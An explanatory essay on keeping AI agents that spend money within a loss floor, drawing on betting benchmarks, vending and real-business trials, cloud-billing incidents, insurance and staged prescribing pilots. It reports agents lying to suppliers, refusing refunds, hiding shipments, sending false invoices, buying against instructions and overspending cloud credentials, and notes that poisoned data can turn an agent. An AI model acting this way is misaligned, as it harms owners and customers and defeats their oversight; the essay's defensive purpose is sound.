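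A person with two years' experience of football forecasting and a week to prepare made 5.1% on 39 bets. By their own probabilities, the strategy had a 38% chance of losing money, so one profitable season is weak evidence that it works.

The main cause of the losses was poor forecasting. On the bets they placed, all five models had less accurate probabilities than the bookmaker, and Kelly staking also loses money in that case. For its first match in one run, Claude Opus 4.6 gave Burnley, a newly promoted team, a 40.1% chance of beating the champions, Manchester City. The odds implied 12.5%, and if that was right, the correct stake on a Burnley win was zero. The model staked £17, a quarter of the Kelly fraction, and added two smaller bets on the same match. It lost all three, £28 in total.

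### Knowing the formula and using it

In seven of the 25 runs, the model wrote code for Kelly staking but never used it to place a bet. GPT-5.4 discussed Kelly at length and then staked flat percentages of its bankroll. In one run, Gemini calculated its stakes as fractions of a fixed £200 instead of its current balance, and still made a profit. In another, it bet 38% of its money across thirteen simultaneous wagers on the second matchday and later went bankrupt.

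Kimi K2.5 made the largest mistake by accident. It had written a correct function for staking a quarter of Kelly, but it kept sending garbled commands and never ran its forecasting program. When it was ahead with about £256, one of those commands staked £251, or 98% of its money, on a match between Burnley and Luton. A betting tool that enforced a floor of £220 would have rejected any stake above £36. Writing the same floor into the model's instructions would not have helped, because the bet was unintended. In a different run, Kimi overrode its own Kelly calculation and deliberately staked everything on its last bet.

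Other runs won a lot and then lost most of it. One GLM-5 run reached £464, began betting on outsiders, and finished with £155. One Kimi run fell from £374 to £25. A floor at 80% of the high-water mark would have preserved at least £371 in the first run and £299 in the second, if both had still reached the same peaks.

A floor of £176, or 80% of the starting money, would have hurt the Opus run that began with the Burnley bet by stopping it before it could recover. After losing that bet, the model rebuilt its forecasts to rely more on the bookmaker's odds. Its balance fell as low as £135 but recovered to £219 by the end of the season.

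Runs in which the model kept updating its approach lost 11% on average, compared with 70% for runs in which it never did. In one run, GPT-5.4 compared its forecasts with the market's, found them slightly worse, and bet a penny on 60% of matchdays. When General Reasoning gave Opus 4.6 the checklist that betting experts had helped write for grading strategies, the model followed only part of it but lost an average of just 0.7% over three runs. Giving it more than 30 research papers on betting did not improve its results.

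### Choosing a stake in a losing game

A football bettor can lose through bad forecasts or bad staking. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) studies staking alone by using games that nobody can beat. The version for NeurIPS 2026 covers six small models from 2024 or 2025: GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini (OpenAI), Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemma-2-9B (Google), Claude-3.5-Haiku (Anthropic), and LLaMA-3.1-8B (Meta). The best current models would probably recognise these games as losing ones, so the results are more useful for showing how an agent can fail than for estimating how often agents do.

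In the main experiment, a model starts with $100 and plays a slot machine that pays three times the stake 30% of the time. Each dollar staked therefore loses 10 cents on average, and the best choice is to stop at once. When every stake was $10, between 0% and 3% of games ended in bankruptcy, depending on the model. When the model could choose any stake from $5 to $100, between 5% and 72% did.

Larger bets could explain that difference, so Lee and colleagues also matched the maximum bet. In one group of games the stake was fixed at $70, and in the other the model could bet any amount up to $70. Averaged over three models, 7% of the fixed-stake games ended in bankruptcy, compared with 53% of the games with chosen stakes. Bankruptcy was also more common with chosen stakes at maximums of $10, $30 and $50. The prompts in this comparison encouraged risk, for instance by asking the model to set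 a target and hinting at hidden patterns. With a plain prompt, two of the three models never went bankrupt.

A further experiment on LLaMA-3.1-8B added one freedom at a time:

| How the stake is set | Bankrupt | Average stake | Average rounds | Bet again after first loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at $70 | 2% | $67.80 | 1.0 | 18% |
| Model chooses once, up to $70 | 5% | $36.60 | 1.9 | 45% |
| Model chooses each round, up to $70 | 85% | $30.90 | 15.9 | 100% |
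| Model chooses each round, up to $100 | 80% | $31.10 | 15.1 | 100% |

The model went bankrupt far more often when it could revise its stake each round, even though its average stake was smaller. It also played about eight times as many rounds as when it chose its stake only once, and playing a losing game for longer makes bankruptcy more likely. Lee and colleagues attribute the danger to choosing a new stake after a loss, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of changing the stake from the effect of continuing to play.

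When models chose their own stakes, the share of their balance that they bet rose by an average of 58% after a loss and 28% after a win. These figures overstate the change because Lee and colleagues counted every decrease as zero. The share also rises after a loss even if the stake stays the same, because the balance is smaller. That effect alone produced a 10% rise when the stake was fixed at $10.

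An agent that stakes the Kelly fraction of its surplus also bets a larger share of its wealth after a win. With wealth of 1,000 and a floor of 800, its stake on the 60% coin rises from 4.0% of wealth to 4.6% after a win or falls to 3.3% after a loss. The models also bet a larger share after wins, although no stake makes sense on this slot machine. They bet a larger share after losses too, when the rule requires a smaller one.

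Lee and colleagues think some models also treat winnings as less valuable than their original money, as people often do. The three replies they quote are weak evidence for this, because none of them distinguishes winnings from original money. In one, GPT-4o-mini had doubled its $100 and set a new target of $500 "to provide a substantial buffer for future rounds".

That reply came from a second game, in which the model could stop or choose one of three losing gambles. Asking the model to set its own target raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%. By a strict count, models given this prompt raised their target during play in 25% to 37% of games. Nobody in these experiments asked a model to set a floor, but a model that raises its target during play may also lower its floor.

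In another test with the $70 maximum, Lee and colleagues told the models that the game loses money on average and that stopping at once has the highest expected value. When the models could choose each stake, this instruction cut the bankruptcy rate from 32% to 2% for Gemini, from 15% to zero for Gemma, and from 82% to 47% for LLaMA. The two GPT models never went bankrupt in this test, with or without the instruction.

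A floor would have limited the losses on the slot machine without making it worth playing. Suppose an agent with $100 has a floor of $80 and bets $5 at a time until its surplus is gone. It loses 50 cents per bet on average, so it will make about 40 bets and lose $20. Without a floor, it would make about 200 bets and lose the full $100. LLaMA lost an average of $60 a game when it chose its own stakes in the main experiment, and this floor would have cut that to at most $20. A floor of $100 would have been better still, because it would have prevented all betting, and a seed allowance has no benefit in a game where the agent has no edge.

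### Running a shop

An agent that runs a shop may build up a surplus. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model gets $500 and has a simulated year to run a vending machine. It has to find suppliers, negotiate prices and pay a daily fee of $2, and the run ends early if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives average final balances as of September 2026. GPT-6 Astra finished with $15,515, GPT-6 Sol with $14,428, Claude Opus 5 with $11,182, Grok 4.7 with $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 with $9,235. An older model, Grok 4.3, finished with $35.

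Some of these profits came from deceiving suppliers or customers. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows it made the number up on purpose. Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the results were its previous distributor's prices. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for. Grok 4.7 refused most customers' refund requests and recorded in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

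Earlier Claude models behaved similarly. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes how Opus 5 ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. The website Claude World quotes an end-of-year review in which Opus 4.6 listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successful strategies and credited it with saving hundreds of dollars.

Dishonesty is not consistently linked to profit. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less. But GPT-6 Astra never lied and had the highest balance of all.

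The rule limits an agent's bets to its winnings, so an account that leaves out debts lets it risk too much. Suppose an agent started with $500, which it may not gamble, and now has $800 in the bank. It owes customers $120 in refunds and a supplier $100 for goods. Its surplus is $80, but an account that records only the bank balance shows a surplus of $300, so the agent could gamble with $220 it owes to others. Refusing a refund would also leave it with more money to bet.

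### Trials with real money

Agents have done worse in short trials with real money. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started and ran five real businesses, beginning on 30 November 2026 with $1,000 for each business, and all 15 lost money (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). GPT-6.2 Astra, which spent little and sold nothing, came first with an average loss of $89. Claude's businesses made 11 of the 12 sales and lost an average of $203, while Gemini's lost an average of $256.

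A floor of $800 would have limited the losses of six businesses and reduced the total loss from $2,742 to about $2,030, but it would not have made any of them profitable. Three days is very little time for a new business to earn back its advertising costs, so these results don't show that the models can't run a business.

*7 AI models ran real businesses* (Bottleneck Labs, September 2026) describes a rougher trial, in which seven agents each received $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing in 72 hours. One of them, Qwen 3.8, sent strangers invoices for work it had not done. The agents' false invoices came to $12,431, and Bottleneck Labs voided them all. If someone had paid one before it was voided, a simple ledger would have recorded the money as winnings, and a rule of gambling only with winnings would have let the agent risk more.

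The agents spent about $360 on purchases and other transactions, but running the models cost around $2,800. A floor that covered only their $300 accounts would have left out most of the cost. A floor on the bankroll alone would also leave out most of the cost in KellyBench, where one GPT-5.4 run used about $2,000 of computing to manage £220.

### What a model can apply to itself

Models can do the arithmetic in the rule, and several wrote correct staking code. An owner can test such code once and have a separate program run it for every bet. The owner shouldn't rely on the model to use it each time.

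A model's estimate of its edge needs more caution. One option is to let the model reduce its stake or stop early at any time, but never exceed a limit it doesn't control. If the estimate is too pessimistic, the owner misses some profit. GPT-5.4 used its judgement this way in the run where it switched to penny bets, without needing permission.

The model should not be able to change its floor, decide when a losing run justifies an exception, or choose which receipts count as winnings. Newer models may be much better at recognising a losing game than the small ones Lee and colleagues tested. But an owner could not have relied on either Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Sol, both recent and capable models, to report its surplus honestly.

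## Keeping and enforcing the account for an agent that spends money

An owner who can't trust a model to report its own surplus needs a separate program that holds the money and keeps the account. For example, suppose an agent buys goods for a small online shop and resells them. Its owner hands over 1,000 and can accept losing 200 of it, so the floor is 800 and the seed allowance is 200. Only the owner can change the floor or the allowance.

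The program treats every order the same way:

1. It works out the most the order could lose, including delivery, refunds and penalties.
2. It subtracts the reserves for all open orders from the surplus. If the new order's largest loss fits into what remains, the program reserves that amount and pays the supplier.
3. If the loss doesn't fit, or nobody can put a limit on it, the program refuses the order.
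4. While the order is open, the program ignores any gain on it.
5. Once nothing more can go wrong, the order settles. The program adds the profit to the balance or subtracts the loss, and releases the reserve.

Paying a supplier doesn't change the balance, because the reserve already covers that money.

### One week of orders

On Monday morning, the agent submits two orders at once. One is for lamps and could lose 110, made up of 90 for the lamps, 10 for delivery and 10 for postage if customers return them. The other is for mugs and could lose 120. Either order would fit within the surplus of 200, but the two together would not. If the program checked both against the same 200 before recording a reserve for either, it would approve both, so it has to handle one order at a time. It approves the lamps, leaving 90 of the surplus, and refuses the mugs. The agent then submits a smaller mug order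 that could lose 80.

| Event | Balance | Reserved | Left to commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: the week starts | 1,000 | 0 | 200 |
| Monday: the program approves the lamps | 1,000 | 110 | 90 |
| Monday: the program refuses the first mug order | 1,000 | 110 | 90 |
| Monday: the program approves the smaller mug order | 1,000 | 190 | 10 |
| Wednesday: a customer buys the lamps for 150 | 1,000 | 190 | 10 |
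| Thursday: the mugs settle with a profit of 30 | 1,030 | 110 | 120 |
| Friday: the lamps settle with a loss of 35 | 995 | 0 | 195 |

Wednesday's sale seems to have made a profit of 50, but the customer can return the lamps until Friday. On Friday half of them come back, too damaged to resell. The agent refunds 75 and pays 10 in postage. It had already spent 100 on the lamps, so it has lost 35 on the order.

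Suppose the program had counted the sale as final on Wednesday. The balance would have risen to 1,050 and the program would have released the lamps' reserve, leaving 170 for the agent to commit to a new order. If the customer had then returned every lamp, and the mugs and the new order had failed too, the agent would have lost 110 + 80 + 170 = 360, leaving it with 640, 160 below the floor.

Likewise, if the agent cancels an order and the supplier promises a refund, the reserve stays in place until the money arrives.

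Holding a reserve until the risk has passed leaves the agent less to commit in the meantime. From Monday to Thursday it had only 10 left, and with a 30-day return period the lamps would have tied up more than half its surplus for a month. The program can release a reserve in stages as parts of the risk expire, for example when the return period ends for half of the lamps.

The account should also include the agent's own running costs. Before each model call, the program should reserve the most that the call could cost. It should also hold back enough to finish any open tasks, or the agent could run out of money for model calls while a customer is waiting for a refund. The owner should set the amount held back, since models tend to underestimate how much of a budget the rest of a task will use.

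### A weekly cap and the price of stopping

A cap of 100 a week is much easier to run, but an agent that wastes the full 100 every week loses 5,200 in a year without breaking the cap. With a seed of 200, the same agent would stop after two weeks. As long as the program limits every loss beforehand, the agent can lose more than 200 only by first earning the extra money.

One advantage of the cap is that it slows losses. An agent with a surplus of 1,000 could lose it all in one morning, whereas the cap would spread the same loss over ten weeks and give the owner time to notice. An owner can use both, the cap to limit the speed of losses and the surplus to limit the total.

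The surplus rule will sometimes stop a good agent. Suppose each order makes or loses 50, and 60% of orders make money. The agent gains 10 per order on average, but it uses up a seed of 200 if its losses ever outnumber its wins by four. By the gambler's ruin formula, the chance of this is (2/3)^4, or about 20%. Orders of 100 would raise that chance to 44%, and orders smaller than 50 would lower it. An owner running five such agents with orders of 50 should expect about one to stop, and can't tell from its balance whether it was unlucky or bad at its job.

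Topping up the wallet automatically to avoid this would bring back the original loss, because an agent that wastes 100 a week would use up 26 seeds in a year and lose the owner 5,200.

*This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a wallet of this kind. It belonged to Branden Jenkins, who runs the software company Maxio. The wallet paid for his coding agent and charged his card another $1,000 whenever it was empty. Many of his staff needed approval to exceed their spending limits, but Jenkins had no limit. He later found that the agent's work over a weekend had cost $1,000, which he could afford but called "pretty annoying".

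If a wallet refills automatically, its balance shows only what remains of the latest payment, not how much the agent has spent in total. The real limit on spending is whatever the bank allows on the card. An owner who wants a floor has to turn off automatic refills and treat each top-up as a new decision to put capital at risk.

### Profits that hide a large loss

An account can be correct to the last penny and still mislead its owner. Suppose the agent finds a supplier that skips safety testing, and makes a profit of 1 on each order. In one order out of 100, a product fails and the shop loses 150. The average result is

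0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 150 = −0.51,

so the agent loses about half a unit per order. Yet the chance of 50 orders without a failure is 0.99^50, or 60%. More often than not, the account will therefore show a profit of 50 after 50 orders, when the expected result was a loss of 25.5. No small losses warn of the large one, just as a calm market gives portfolio insurers no warning of a sudden jump in prices.

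If the program reserves the full 150 each time, the damage stays within the surplus. The agent can place only one order at a time, and the first failure will stop it unless it has already completed at least 100 orders. (After 100 profits of 1, the surplus is 300, so a loss of 150 leaves just enough for another order.)

If nobody has anticipated the claim, and the program therefore records the maximum loss on an order as only 10, it will allow 20 orders at once, with a true exposure of 3,000. Two failures would take the agent below its floor. False profits then increase the exposure, because 50 successful orders raise the surplus to 250 and the program starts to allow 25 orders at once.

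Reading the contract to find out who pays when a product injures someone is quicker than waiting for more evidence. The deal breaks even if one order in 151 fails. To rule out a losing deal with about 95% confidence, the owner would need to see about 450 orders in a row without a failure, because a supplier with exactly the break-even failure rate would still have about a 5% chance of completing that many. The shop may not place 450 orders in a year.

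The settlement date matters here too. If customers can bring claims for two years but the program releases the reserve after a month, the agent may have spent its "winnings" on other orders long before the first claim arrives.

### Bills that arrive outside the wallet

The program can refuse only spending that passes through it. An agent with credentials for a cloud-computing account can incur a debt without using its wallet, and the owner finds out when the provider charges the card.

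In May 2026, an AI agent ran up a bill of $6,531.30 on Amazon Web Services (AWS) while trying to scan DN42, a network that hobbyists run to practise internet routing. The network engineer Lan Tian documented the case in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026). The operator had given the agent full access to an AWS account and a deadline. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), the agent chose five large servers with 48 processors each, then ran its setup instructions repeatedly, creating another copy of the whole system each time. The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged the card. AWS later agreed to reduce the bill to $1,894. Members of the network estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

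An agent stuck in a loop can cost far more. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, recounts a case from Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security consultants. A financial company had an agent that corrected errors in its accounts. With no attacker involved, the tool it used to reformat a corrupted entry failed, and the agent kept trying. In under an hour it made more than 15,000 paid calls to other software, ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live transactions.

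Each of those calls cost only about $3.30, so a limit on the size of a single payment would not have helped. A program that deducted the cost of each call from a $200 surplus would have stopped the agent after about 60 calls, or less than 15 seconds at the loop's average speed.

An agent's owner can also lose money when someone steals the agent's keys, even if the agent does nothing wrong. InfoQ describes a three-person agency whose AWS bill was normally $10 to $15 a month. Attackers stole its access keys and ran up $14,000 in one day by using Claude models through the account. The agency had expected its own chatbot to cost less than $100, but its keys gave access to every model that AWS offered. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) puts victims' losses from such thefts in the hundreds of thousands of dollars, and *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up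 bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports charges above $100,000 in one day.

The exposure from a key is the largest bill anyone could run up with it before the owner revokes it, whatever the agent plans to do with it. If the account has no spending limit, the rule forbids the agent to hold the key.

An owner can make that exposure small enough to reserve. Tobias Schmidt, the consultant who described the agency's case, recommends rules that prevent an agent from starting expensive machines. Suppose the agent has its own account, in which it can start at most two small machines, each costing 1 a day and shutting down after a week. The program can then reserve 14, the most the two machines can cost, and hand over the key. The key should also expire at the end of the week, or whoever holds it could start two more machines.

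### Many copies and one account

Owners often run several copies of an agent, and together they can risk far too much even if each copy passes its own check. Ten copies with a seed of 200 each can lose 2,000. If the owner can afford to lose only 200 in total, all ten have to share one surplus, and the program has to record the amount reserved for one copy before it responds to the next copy's request.

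The copies may also fail together, because they run on the same model and often buy from the same suppliers. Suppose 100 copies each place an order with a 1% chance of losing 150. If the failures are independent, one copy fails on average, and the chance that ten or more fail is about 1 in 13 million, so a reserve of 1,500 would be generous. But if all the failures have one cause, such as a faulty model update, there is a 1% chance of losing 15,000 at once. The expected loss is 150 in both cases, so an average over many ordinary weeks wouldn't show the difference.

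Adding more copies doesn't spread this risk. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, give a formula for agents that share a failure with probability q. As the number of agents grows, the variance of the average loss per agent approaches

q(1 − q) × (average loss in a shared failure − average loss otherwise)².

When q is 1% and each loss is either 150 or nothing, the average loss is only 1.50, but the standard deviation stays at about 15 per agent even for a million agents.

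The exposure rule would require a surplus of 15,000 for the 100 orders, whether or not the failures are related. This is expensive if the failures are independent, and an owner who runs many agents will want to reserve less. How safely the owner can do so depends on how strong the evidence is that the agents can't all fail for the same reason.

### Why the check belongs outside the model

A spending rule in an agent's instructions works only if the agent follows it, and in some KellyBench runs the model never used the staking code it had written itself. The accounting agent responded to each failure by trying again, and a model stuck in a loop like this may never check its budget.

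An attacker may also take control of the agent. Mandiant warns that a single poisoned data source can turn a trusted agent against the organisation that runs it. An attacker who can rewrite the agent's goals can also tell it that the owner has lowered the floor. A separate program still has the old floor and blocks any spending that would breach it.

For this to work, the agent must have no other way to pay. It shouldn't know the card number or hold an unrestricted cloud key. It sends a request, and the program makes the payment if the account can cover the largest possible loss. The program must look up that loss in its own table of order types, because an agent that could enter the figure itself could understate it to get any order approved. The agent may read the account but not write to it. Mandiant's accounting agent had permission to write directly to its company's billing databases.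 An agent with that kind of access to its own account could raise its balance without earning the money.

Churchill recommends limiting calls per minute as well as setting a budget, and checking both limits before each paid action. An agent that reaches either limit should stop and alert a person. Likewise, the program should refuse new orders while it can't reach its own records.

### What providers can enforce

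Cloud companies and model providers already offer spending controls, and some owners will want to use those instead of writing a program. Many of these act too late. According to InfoQ, AWS budget controls use billing data that can be up to 24 hours old, so they respond after the agent has spent the money. Most of the rest of this table comes from Guildwise HQ's *Provider spend caps as the last brake for an AI agent team* (2026), which draws on the companies' own documentation.

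| Control | When it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| AWS budget action | Up to a day or more after the spending | Restricts further spending |
| OpenAI spend alert | When monthly usage reaches a threshold | Sends a message and stops nothing |
| OpenAI hard limit | When tracked spending reaches the limit | Makes further requests fail |
| Anthropic spend limit | When usage reaches the limit | Makes requests fail until access resumes |
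| AWS rule against large machines | Before a machine starts | Blocks the request |

When an agent asks to start a machine or call a model, AWS logs the request within minutes, long before the cost appears in the billing data. An owner who sets alerts on those requests can catch a runaway agent within the same hour.

The hard limits at OpenAI and Anthropic do stop an agent, but each covers only what the agent spends with that provider. Anthropic's overall cap renews every month, so it has the weakness of any monthly loss limit. An owner can also give an agent its own Anthropic workspace, but by default the workspace has the same limit as the whole organisation.

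Isuru Fonseka, a developer in Sydney, believed he had a $250 spending cap with Google. After attackers got into his account, he woke up to charges of about 17,000 Australian dollars. *Everyone is navigating AI security in real time* (2026), which follows reporting by The Register, explains that Google's systems had automatically moved him to a higher billing tier because of his account history. Such upgrades raised customers' limits to as much as $100,000 without their explicit consent. Google refunded him after The Register published the story. An owner who relies on a provider's limit should check regularly that it hasn't changed, and should test that requests fail when the agent reaches it.

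### What a payment record can prove

Payment companies are building systems that let a shop confirm that an agent has permission to buy. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them, along with x402, a system for moving the money. Google's Agent Payments Protocol records that the user either approved a particular basket of goods or allowed the agent to buy within certain conditions. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent serves a similar purpose using a chain of signed credentials, and shows the shop and the payment network only the details each needs. With x402, a website can request payment and a program can pay automatically. None of the three includes a way to hold funds until delivery or to compensate a user for a loss.

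Permission can also go wrong before the payment starts. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. If the user connected the agent to the shop weeks earlier and that connection is still valid, the shop sees an ordinary order. The instruction not to buy stays with the company that runs the agent. Even if each company's records are accurate, nothing links the charge to the task.

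The article suggests turning each request into limits, such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase", that the shop and the payment service can check before every action. The AI AGENT Act, a bill in the US Senate, would require some agents to keep real-time records of their actions and would direct a federal agency to identify or develop standards for proving that a user authorized an agent. It would not expressly require evidence connecting the records of all the companies involved.

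A surplus check would have let the agent buy the $30 shirt, because the surplus was $200. The owner needs a second check on whether the task allows a purchase at all. Even when a purchase is permitted, the owner may not be able to afford the loss. That depends on the agent's other open orders and past results, which a shop has no reason to know.

### Escrow and insurance for larger losses

Some worthwhile orders could lose more than the whole surplus. An owner can refuse them, put up more money, or find someone else to cover part of the loss. Hua and colleagues propose the Agentic Risk Standard for the last option.

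For jobs where the user risks only a fee, the standard uses escrow, in which a third party holds the payment and releases it once an evaluator confirms that the work meets the agreement. This makes the agent less likely to pay and get nothing, but it usually doesn't reduce the reserve. If the shop's agent buys the lamps through escrow and they never arrive, it gets its 90 back. But the lamps may arrive in perfect condition and fail to sell, so the most it can lose is the same as without escrow.

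Other jobs, such as exchanging currency or trading shares, require the user to hand over money before anyone can check the result. For these, the standard adds an underwriter, a company that agrees to cover certain losses for a premium. It can also require the business doing the job to put up collateral, which the business forfeits if a covered failure occurs. In one example, a user wants to change $10 into Canadian dollars. The business charges a $2 fee and deposits $1 as collateral, and the underwriter asks for a 20-cent premium. If the business refuses to deposit the collateral, the job can go ahead only if the user signs a statement accepting the full risk.

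When an assistant agent acts for its owner, the money moves once the assistant and either the owner or the underwriter have approved. The assistant can therefore release the owner's money without asking the owner if the underwriter approves. The underwriter decides whether the risk is acceptable to itself, so the owner's program still has to check that any uncovered loss fits within the surplus. An owner's signature accepting the full risk should also go through the program, because signing for a loss larger than the surplus in effect lowers the floor.

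How much of a loss can the agent leave out of its reserve? Xu and colleagues describe a typical policy with a deductible D, a limit C and a share ρ that the customer keeps. If the insurer accepts that the agent caused a loss S, it pays

(1 − ρ) × min(S − D, C),

or nothing if the loss is below the deductible. Suppose an order could lose 500, the deductible is 100, the limit is 400, and the customer keeps 10%. The insurer would pay 360. With a premium of 20, the agent could lose at most 160, which fits within a surplus of 200. But if the order could really lose 1,000, the insurer would still pay only 360 and the agent would lose 660. And if the insurer rejected the claim on the 500 loss, the agent would lose 520. An owner who reserves 160 is relying on the wording of the policy and on the insurer's ability to pay, and can no longer say that the agent will never fall below its floor.

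Hua and colleagues tested their standard in a simulation of 5,000 transactions with an average failure chance of 15%. When the underwriter charged only the expected cost of claims, users bought cover for 45% of transactions and their losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter became insolvent. When it charged twice the expected cost, it stayed solvent, but only 13% of transactions had cover and losses fell by 24%. These figures slightly overstate the benefit because they leave out the premiums users paid and count every claim as paid, even after the underwriter had run out of money. A margin of 10% was enough to keep the underwriter solvent when it knew the risks exactly.

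The underwriter did much worse in a version where it failed to recognise any risky transaction. It set its premiums far too low, 82% of users took out cover, and it finished about 67,000 in debt. Low premiums for an agent may therefore mean that the insurer doesn't understand what the agent does.

An insurer that knew the odds, however, could reveal a hidden loss through its price. It would charge at least 1.50 per order for full cover on the untested products, which is more than the 1 that the agent earns when everything goes well. The owner would learn of the loss from the first quote, instead of waiting for what might be 450 orders to see it in the account.

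Nobody has much data for setting such prices yet. Xu and colleagues argue that an insurer can't sensibly cover a general-purpose agent, because the agent's next task may be nothing like its last. An insurer can cover an agent with a defined role, limited permissions and a history of similar tasks, but the price should still depend on the customer as well as the model. In their simulated portfolio, charging every user of a model the same premium made low-risk customers overpay by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while some financial firms underpaid by up to $55,000.

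They also point out that insurance moves a loss to someone else without preventing it. A review before a risky action can prevent the loss, and is worthwhile if it reduces expected claims by more than it costs. On 1,000 records of real coding agents at work, reviews triggered by an agent's recent actions cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. However, the researchers assigned the losses by formula because insurers have no published history of claims against agents. Their risk score is also a weak predictor. Given one failed task and one successful task, it ranks the failed one as riskier about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

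Wenyue Hua, who led the work on the Agentic Risk Standard, says in Lichtenberg's *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (2026) that "probability is not a guarantee". The article imagines an agent that should convert $10,000 into Canadian dollars but instead makes an unauthorised bet with borrowed money. Such a bet can lose more than $10,000, and an insurance policy with a $10,000 limit would leave the owner to pay the rest. The program that holds the money could have blocked the bet by allowing only currency conversions, which would have cost much less than insuring against it.

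## Giving an agent more authority as its record improves

The online shop's account works because every loss is in money and falls on the owner. Many agents mainly put other things at risk, such as a website's availability or a patient's health. As such an agent proves reliable, its owner may still want to give it more action authority, meaning permission to take actions that affect the world without asking each time. The owner must then decide what counts as winnings. Software engineers and statisticians have each found an answer that works in their field.

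### Minutes of downtime

Engineers at Google set a reliability target for a service and treat the failures the target permits as an error budget. A target of 99.9% over 30 days allows about 43 minutes of downtime, which is 0.1% of 43,200 minutes. The target is the floor, and the unused minutes are the surplus. Each software release puts some of those minutes at risk, because a change can break the service.

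If the budget covers a rolling 30 days, an outage counts until it is 30 days old, so one bad day can use up the whole budget and freeze releases for a month (Google Cloud, 2018). Google Cloud concedes that this may be unacceptable in practice, but says the team should at least release much less often while it fixes the cause. It also suggests waiting until a fifth of the budget, about 9 minutes, is available again before resuming normal releases, so that the next small fault doesn't cause another freeze.

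Google Cloud's worked examples assume a service that normally uses half its error budget on background errors, leaving about 22 minutes for other failures. Engineers block releases once the service has used the full budget and nobody has found the cause. According to *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), the policy protects customers from repeated failures and gives developers a reason to balance reliability against new features, and isn't meant as a punishment.

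An error budget is more like a monthly loss limit than winnings, because it renews instead of accumulating. A service with a 99.9% uptime target that runs perfectly for a year still has only 43 minutes of allowed downtime for the next 30 days.

### Discoveries that pay for more tests

Statisticians have a closer equivalent. Any test of a hypothesis can produce a false discovery, an apparent effect that is only chance. Someone who tests 100 nonexistent effects at the usual 5% level should expect about five. Foster and Stine, in *Alpha-Investing*, limit these errors by giving the researcher an account of "alpha-wealth". Before test j, the researcher chooses a level αⱼ, the chance of a false discovery if there is no real effect. The wealth W then changes as follows:

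- After a discovery: Wⱼ = Wⱼ₋₁ + ω
- After no discovery: Wⱼ = Wⱼ₋₁ − αⱼ/(1 − αⱼ)

Here ω is a fixed reward. The researcher may not choose a level at which the possible loss exceeds the current wealth. This is the same as the exposure rule, and the starting wealth acts as a seed allowance.

Suppose the starting wealth and the reward for a discovery are both 0.05. A test at the 2% level that yields no discovery reduces wealth by 0.02/0.98, or 0.0204, to 0.0296. If the next test yields a discovery, wealth rises to 0.0796, and the researcher can then run a test at a level of up to 7.4%.

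False discoveries earn the reward too, because nobody knows at the time which ones are false. But the researcher can't keep testing on these rewards alone, because when there is no effect to find, a test at the 2% level has a 2% chance of gaining 0.05 and a 98% chance of losing 0.0204, for an average loss of 0.019.

With these settings, the expected number of false discoveries is at most 5% of one more than the expected number of all discoveries. A researcher who expects 99 discoveries may therefore expect up to five false ones. As Foster and Stine note, this is a weaker guarantee than a limit on the average proportion of discoveries that are false. More true discoveries allow more false ones, which is reasonable when other people will check the findings but would be much harder to defend if each false discovery injured somebody.

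### Prescribing in stages

Owners usually extend an agent's authority in stages, without any account of this kind. In Utah, Nolla Health is running a pilot in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it. For the next 500, the system prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians check a sample each week. At every stage, the system can choose only from preapproved skin treatments, and it doesn't treat severe acne.

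An earlier Utah pilot, run by the company Doctronic, uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, the first stage covers 250 patients with review in real time, and the second covers 1,000 with review afterwards. Physicians were still approving every renewal after seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

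These stages are defined by numbers of patients, which don't measure success. An owner who copies the scheme should also decide what counts as a failure, and which results let the agent move up or send it back. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations. A system with 96% agreement would have about 20 failures in 500 cases if every disagreement counted as one. It might have none if only injuries counted, though some injuries take months to appear.

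Doctronic's reviewers agreed with 91% of the renewals that the AI recommended. When a reviewer asked for more information, a second physician looked at the case. After these second reviews, 97% of the renewals had been approved by at least one physician. The failure rate is therefore 9% if failure means that the first reviewer didn't agree, or 3% if it means that no physician approved the renewal. All these reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has begun an independent review.

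### What a clean record proves

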